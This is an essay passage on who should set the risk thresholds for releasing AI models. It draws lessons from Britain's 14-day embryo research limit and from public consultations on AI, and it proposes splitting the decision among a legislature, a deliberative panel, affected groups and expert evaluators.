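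These points all support deferring to experts on the estimate, though they have less force for the other two judgments. It takes years of training to estimate how likely a model is to help someone make a virus, but much less to understand the question of how many false alarms are worth accepting to avoid one miss. Experts do have to explain the consequences first, including how a restriction would hinder medical research. The aviation standard also gets more deference than an acceptable crash rate that an airline set for itself and kept private, because a regulator answerable to elected politicians issued the standard and anyone can read it and object.

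The need for speed is a reason to decide the cut-off in advance. A town decides how many fire engines to pay for and which buildings need sprinklers before a fire starts, because there is no time to vote during one. Governments can also act quickly when they have the power to. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that on 12 June 2026, soon after the release of Mythos 5 and Fable 5, the US government suspended access to both models for all foreign nationals. Whether or not that decision was right, it shows that people outside a company can also act in time.

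To protect dangerous information, a company could publish its cut-off and its limit on added deaths but show the test results only to auditors with security clearance. The public would still have to defer to those auditors on whether the company had applied the numbers honestly.

The argument for broad deference to experts is strongest when nobody foresaw the choice. Evaluators may find that a model fails a task in a way the scoring rules don't cover, or that it has an ability for which no one has set a threshold. When the decision can't wait, they have to make it themselves. But their decision need not become the permanent rule. They can restrict the model temporarily and let a publicly accountable body confirm or reverse the decision.

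## The 14-day embryo limit and public forums on AI: where the public comes in

In 1984, a public committee in Britain proposed that scientists be allowed to keep a human embryo growing in the laboratory for no more than 14 days, and Parliament made that limit law in 1990. Biologists could describe how an embryo develops, but that did not settle when experiments on it should stop. No public forum seems to have set a comparable limit for AI, though companies and researchers have consulted the public on other questions about it.

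### The Warnock committee's choice

The question arose because in vitro fertilisation (IVF), in which doctors fertilise an egg outside the body, gave scientists embryos to study. The Baker Institute's *The Warnock Report and International Human Embryo Research Policies* traces the 14-day limit to a US government report of 1979, but the limit never became US law. The British government appointed its own committee in 1982, under the philosopher Mary Warnock. Warnock recalled in *Moral Thinking and Government Policy* that the committee's task was to recommend policies and safeguards after considering the ethical implications as well as the social and legal ones.

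The biologist Anne McLaren first taught the members the embryology they needed. In BBVA OpenMind's *Ethics and Embryology*, a member of the committee describes the early embryo as a loose collection of cells that have not yet specialised. At about 14 days, a line of cells called the primitive streak appears, showing where the body will form. After that, the embryo can no longer split into identical twins. Some people therefore treat the streak as the beginning of a definite individual, though Prospect's *Should the 14-day limit on embryo research be extended* finds no real biological justification for doing so.

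The streak gave the committee a place to draw a line, but people who accept the same biology can still defend very different limits:

| What someone thinks matters most | The limit this supports | Would it allow 28 days? |
|---|---|---|
| An embryo has the moral status of a person from fertilisation | No research at all | No |
| The embryo can no longer become twins | About 14 days | No |
| The embryo might feel something | Later than 28 days, since Prospect notes that it still has no sensation then | Yes |
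| An early embryo is only a cluster of cells | None | Yes |

The European Institute of Bioethics points out that the compromise satisfied neither the people in the first row nor those in the last.

Warnock also had a practical reason for choosing a number of days over a stage of development. According to Progress Educational Trust's *The Warnock Report and the 14-day rule*, she wanted a rule that everyone could apply consistently and regulators could monitor. BioEdge's *Another call to abolish the 14-day rule for human embryo research* quotes her remark that "everyone can count up to 14". An inspector can check a date in a laboratory's records, whereas two embryologists might disagree about whether a streak has appeared, as the pathologists did about the rats' tumours.

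The Spectator (1984) objected that development is continuous and offers no natural boundary. The magazine accepted that the law often draws precise lines where nature has none, such as the age of consent, but thought the committee would embarrass itself by trying to justify its line on general grounds. The criticism is partly right, because nothing about day 14 explains why research on day 15 should be a crime. But a precise line doesn't need a special fact to justify its exact position. Driving doesn't suddenly become dangerous between 30 and 31 miles an hour, yet there are good reasons to have a speed limit and to set it near there.

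### How Parliament made it law

The minister responsible published the report quickly so that the public could comment on its 63 recommendations. In a Commons debate that November, he quoted the committee's admission that "there will not be universal agreement about where these barriers should be placed" (Hansard, 1984). In the Lords debate, an opponent objected that Parliament would be declaring that some human beings were not persons so that others could use them (Hansard, *Human Fertilisation*).

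Scientists continued their research in the meantime without legally binding rules, although two medical bodies set up a voluntary licensing authority in 1985. When Parliament legislated, it could either ban all embryo research or permit it for limited purposes, according to the Nuffield Council on Bioethics. It permitted the research but forbade anyone to keep an embryo after the primitive streak appears. To prevent arguments about when that is, the Act treats the streak as having appeared by the end of the 14th day at the latest, so keeping an embryo growing until day 15 is illegal even if no streak is visible.

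The 14-day limit was easy to recognize as a value judgment. A member of the Warnock Committee, writing for BBVA OpenMind, calls its recommendations "plainly moral". The committee's *Report of the Committee of Inquiry into Human Fertilisation and Embryology* (1984) included three formal dissents by members who disagreed about surrogacy or embryo research. A total ban was a real option for Parliament. Anyone can also understand 14 days, whereas a reader has to work through several footnotes to learn what Anthropic's CB-2 threshold permits.

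The 14-day limit is clearer than the reasons for it. *Should we extend the 14-day period for cultivating human embryos*, published by the Progress Educational Trust, reports that many people think the primitive streak is the beginning of the nervous system, which in fact comes much later. They may therefore support the limit because of a biological mistake. Even a limit set openly on moral grounds can seem more scientific than it is if it coincides with something visible under a microscope.

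An embryo's age is also much easier to establish than a model's abilities. The 14-day limit resembles a compute threshold more than a capability threshold, because both are simple to check but only loosely connected to what people care about.

### The pressure to extend the limit

For decades the 14-day limit barely restricted scientists, because they couldn't keep embryos alive that long. In 2016 two teams grew them for 12 or 13 days. The Nuffield Council then held a workshop that found no particular reason to expect rapid progress from longer experiments. In the Nuffield Foundation's *Nuffield Council on Bioethics publishes collection of views*, the Council's former chair doubts that Parliament would consider a change without a much clearer scientific case.

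Others think the case for extending the limit is now strong enough. Williams and Johnson find none of the arguments against an extension convincing and propose a new objective limit. In 2024 the UK's fertility regulator recommended 28 days (Progress Educational Trust, *UK regulator recommends extending human embryo research limit to 28 days*). The American law professor Henry Greely agreed in 2016 that lines are most necessary where nature provides none, but he saw no line after 14 days that most people would accept (quoted in Center for Genetics and Society, *The Push to Change the 14-Day Rule*).

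Better evidence about what scientists could learn from embryos in their third and fourth weeks, for example about miscarriage, would strengthen the argument for a 28-day limit. But it would not persuade someone who thinks an embryo becomes an individual when it can no longer form twins, because that objection does not depend on how useful the research is.

Britain has held two public dialogues on the 14-day limit. In one of them, in 2023, 70 people spent over 15 hours discussing it with scientists, ethicists and others (Babraham Institute, 2023). Progress Educational Trust's *Public open to doubling of 14-day limit on embryo research* reports that many of them supported some extension, hoping it would lead to more successful IVF and fewer miscarriages. The 2023 dialogue recommended consulting more people from more communities.

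The second dialogue was larger. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *Citizens’ Summit to explore public views on future of the ‘14-day rule’* (2026) describes a plan for more than 100 people, chosen to reflect the UK population, to meet six times over two months, for 25 hours in total. Another 135 people, including some from groups that medical research tends to overlook, had already taken part in separate workshops. Summit participants listened to fictional conversations, such as one between a Christian father and his daughter who disagree about embryo research. The group overseeing the project included embryologists, ethicists and a consultant on faith. It advised that the final report should cover views in favour of a lower limit and of no limit, according to the minutes in the Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *14-day rule for Human Embryo Research Public Dialogue Oversight Group Meeting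 5* (2026).

Neither dialogue has changed the law so far. In early December 2026, the Nuffield Council still presented the future of the rule as an open question. The Dutch parliament changed its law in November but kept the 14-day limit. Infobae's *Países Bajos aprobó una ley que permite crear embriones humanos* (2026) reports that scientists in the Netherlands may now create embryos purely for research, as long as they keep them for no more than 14 days and never implant them. The Senate approved this by 38 votes to 35.

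The British regulator can recommend a 28-day limit, but only Parliament can change the Act. Anthropic, by contrast, rewrote its CB-2 threshold on its own two weeks before applying it to Claude Mythos 5. Parliament's control makes the embryo limit much harder to weaken for convenience, but it also makes mistakes slower to correct, which would be a more serious disadvantage for AI.

### What the public has decided about AI

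In June 2023 the Collective Intelligence Project, a US nonprofit, asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans what mattered most to them in making AI safe. OpenAI had agreed to consider the results and respond. Participants chose between two statements at a time and could also add their own, according to the project's report, *Participatory AI Risk Prioritization* (2023). The final list had 136 statements, 92 written by the organisers and 44 by participants.

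The highest-ranked statement concerned relying too much on something people don't understand, and the second called for sufficient regulation. The lowest-ranked called for getting rid of regulations and letting AI "run wild". The organisers sorted the statements into 15 categories, and the three about managing risk (oversight, understanding and governance) ranked above every category about a particular danger. Six participants then discussed the results with OpenAI.

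This is reasonable evidence that Americans wanted someone to control AI, but it could not have produced a threshold. Someone who ranks preventing violence above fact-checking hasn't said how likely the violence must be before a company holds back a model, or how many useful answers she would give up to prevent it. The organisers also grouped biological weapons under misuse with scams, surveillance and censorship. They removed statements they couldn't act on, such as one participant's view that humanity should not be dabbling in AI at all, so the exercise left out the strictest possible answer, that no level of ability is acceptable.

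In its response, OpenAI agreed that overreliance needed more thorough evaluation and described work it was already doing, but it did not promise any limit. Two months later, in December 2023, it published its first safety framework, with thresholds that its own staff had set.

Later projects have mostly asked the public how models should behave. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Alignment Assemblies* describes a project with Anthropic in which about 1,000 Americans helped to write principles for training a model. OpenAI funded ten teams to develop ways of collecting public input, and its *Collective Alignment* says the next step is to use such input to shape its models' behaviour. The Collective Intelligence Project has also run Global Dialogues, a series of surveys that each include roughly 1,000 people from dozens of countries. In 2025 Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab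 announced a forum on AI agents with several technology companies. None of these projects seems to have set a capability threshold, or an acceptable probability of catastrophe that a developer then adopted.

A pollster who asks people for the highest chance of an AI catastrophe they would accept would need to specify a period of time, or the answers would mean little. A 1 per cent chance spread over 50 years is about 0.02 per cent a year, whereas 1 per cent every year adds up to a chance of about 39 per cent over 50 years. People would also need to know what they would get in return, since they may accept a much higher risk for a cure for cancer than for a better chatbot.

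In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people at nearly all mental tasks, until there is both broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely and "strong public buy-in". Proof of safety would therefore not be enough if people didn't want the technology. The burden would be on developers, because the ban would stay in place while the public was undecided. But the statement does not define strong buy-in, and a 60 per cent threshold in an opinion poll, a referendum and a vote in Congress could easily give different answers.

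### Which people should make which choice

Asking "the public" about a threshold as a whole is unlikely to work, because the choices inside it need different things from the people who make them. A reasonable way to divide them is as follows:

| Choice | Who should make it | Why |
|---|---|---|
| How much harm counts, and how probable it may be | A legislature | It can bind companies, and voters can replace its members |
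| How many false alarms are worth accepting to avoid one miss | A deliberative panel, with its answer put to a vote of the legislature | Members have time to learn about both errors and hear from people who disagree |
| Who has to put up with the restrictions, and in what form | The groups affected, together with officials | They know which work the restrictions would stop |
| What the model can do | Experts | The tests require specialised knowledge |

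A deliberative panel is a group of ordinary people, chosen to reflect the population, who study a question together before they answer it. Its members would not need to put a value on a pandemic. The organisers could ask them to imagine a series of borderline models and say how many harmless ones they would restrict in order to catch one dangerous one. Someone who would restrict up to *n* is treating a miss as *n* times as bad as a false alarm, and the earlier formula for the cut-off becomes

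$$p^* = \frac{1}{n + 1}$$

Suppose the legislature decides that no model may add more than a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of an attack that kills over 50 people. The panel decides that it is worth requiring safeguards on up to 20 harmless models to catch one dangerous one, which makes the cut-off about 4.8 per cent. Experts then test a new model and put the chance that it exceeds the legislature's limit at 7 per cent, so the developer must add safeguards. The developer would not have to if the experts had said 3 per cent, or if the panel had chosen a ratio of nine to one, which would make the cut-off 10 per cent. A critic of the outcome can tell whether she disagrees with the experts' estimate, the panel's ratio or the legislature's limit.

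Vaccine researchers might then report that the proposed filter blocks half their questions, and suggest that the developer verify laboratories instead of individual scientists. Hospital staff, who would be among the first exposed in an outbreak, might want a stricter filter until that verification works. Both groups know things that a random panel doesn't, but neither should have a veto, because people who bear a burden have a reason to exaggerate it, as companies do.

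The legislature could choose the ratio itself, and it has a better claim to do so than an unelected panel. But legislators seldom spend 25 hours on one question, and AI companies can lobby them. A panel's answer should still go to a vote. In Ireland, a citizens' assembly of 99 people recommended changing the constitution on abortion in 2017, a parliamentary committee considered the recommendation, and voters approved the change in a 2018 referendum. OpenAI promised the 2023 assembly on AI only that it would listen and respond.

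### Kitcher's informed citizens and Pamuk's science court

In *Science, Truth, and Democracy* (2001), the philosopher Philip Kitcher proposes an ideal for public decisions about science. Research is "well-ordered" if it matches what a group representing every point of view in society would choose after learning the relevant facts and one another's needs. Kitcher rejects leaving the research agenda to scientists. He also rejects a simple vote, which he calls vulgar democracy, because voters may not know what the research could achieve or how it would affect other people.

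No such ideal discussion has ever taken place, so somebody has to guess what it would conclude. A company could easily guess that well-informed people would agree with it. As a partial remedy, Kitcher suggests in *Science in a Democratic Society* (2011) that small groups of citizens go behind the scenes, learn how scientists reach their conclusions and report back to everyone else. For AI, such a group might observe a model's evaluation and tell the public how the evaluators dealt with results near a pass mark.

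The political theorist Zeynep Pamuk relies more on open disagreement. In *Politics and Expertise* (2021), she proposes a science court in which experts on opposing sides of a policy question present their evidence and question one another before a jury of citizens. She adapts the idea from the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz, who in the 1960s wanted scientists to act as judges and rule only on the facts. Pamuk gives the decision to citizens because she doubts that anyone can separate facts from values that neatly.

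A court could have examined whether Claude Mythos 5 had crossed CB-2. One side would have stressed the exercise in which generalist biologists beat specialists at protecting rice, and the other would have stressed that every plan for a biological catastrophe had a critical gap. Each side would have had reason to expose the other's assumptions, such as the assumption that a team could not simply hire someone to fill the gap. When a company reports on its own model, its evaluators have much less reason to look for weaknesses in its case.

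This format can make a question seem evenly balanced when nearly all specialists agree, because it gives each side an advocate. Tobacco companies created that impression for years about smoking and cancer. This matters less for capability thresholds, where specialists often do disagree and few have seen the evidence. A court suits a disputed verdict on one model, while Kitcher's slower, less combative discussion is better for settling a ratio that will apply to all models.

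### Objections to public decisions

Many people would come to a panel knowing little about AI, but they can learn. One of the six participants who met OpenAI in 2023 had thought he could teach a chatbot new traits by talking to it, and learned at the meeting that chatbots generally don't work that way. Warnock's committee also had to learn embryology from McLaren before it could recommend anything. A panel's organisers should still test whether members have understood what they were taught, because people can leave a long discussion more confident without being better informed.

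The wording of a question can also change the answer. In an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman (1981), people chose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600. When the experimenters described the first as saving 200 people for certain, 72 per cent chose it. When they described the same programme as one in which 400 people would die, only 22 per cent did. Likewise, a panel might give one ratio if asked how many dangerous models to catch and another if asked how many scientists to obstruct.

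This is a serious problem for any single survey question. Organisers can reduce it by giving each wording to half the panel, then showing everyone both sets of answers and letting them reconsider. If the two halves still disagree, organisers should report a range of ratios. Leaving the choice to experts would not avoid the problem, since a 1982 study found doctors about as susceptible to such wording as patients. Organisers also don't always control the outcome. In the 2023 assembly, they wrote two-thirds of the statements, but participants wrote all of the top five.

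Secrecy is harder to deal with. A panel can choose a ratio without learning which step a model helps with in making a pathogen, but a jury judging a particular model needs at least some of the evidence. American courts face the same difficulty in trials involving classified information, where judges can allow a summary in place of the original document. Whoever writes the summary could slant it, so a science court should require cleared experts from both sides to agree on the text. Where they can't agree without revealing something dangerous, the jury would have to decide without that evidence, and its verdict would deserve less weight.

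The embryo limit took eight years to get from the appointment of a committee to an Act of Parliament, which is far too slow for AI, but the committee itself reported within two years. The sessions of the 2026 summit took only two months. A panel could therefore review its ratio every year, and evaluators could apply the latest ratio to each new model without waiting for another meeting. A panel can't quickly decide about a danger nobody has described to it, so in that case a temporary restriction has to come first.

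The hardest objection is that a majority may accept a risk on behalf of people who refuse it. If 60 per cent of a country would take a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe in exchange for faster medical progress, the other 40 per cent face that risk too. But requiring everyone's consent would let one person deny a treatment to all the patients who want it. A legislature can protect the minority to some extent by setting an upper limit on risk that no benefit can justify exceeding, as British nuclear regulators do, and letting the panel choose only levels below it.

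No legislature can do this for people in other countries. Many governments adopted a version of the 14-day limit without a treaty, and a country that disagrees can set a different limit without endangering its neighbours. But an epidemic that began with an American AI model would reach people who have no vote in the United States. Congress could invite foreign members onto a panel and count deaths abroad equally in its limit, which would give those people some influence but not a vote.
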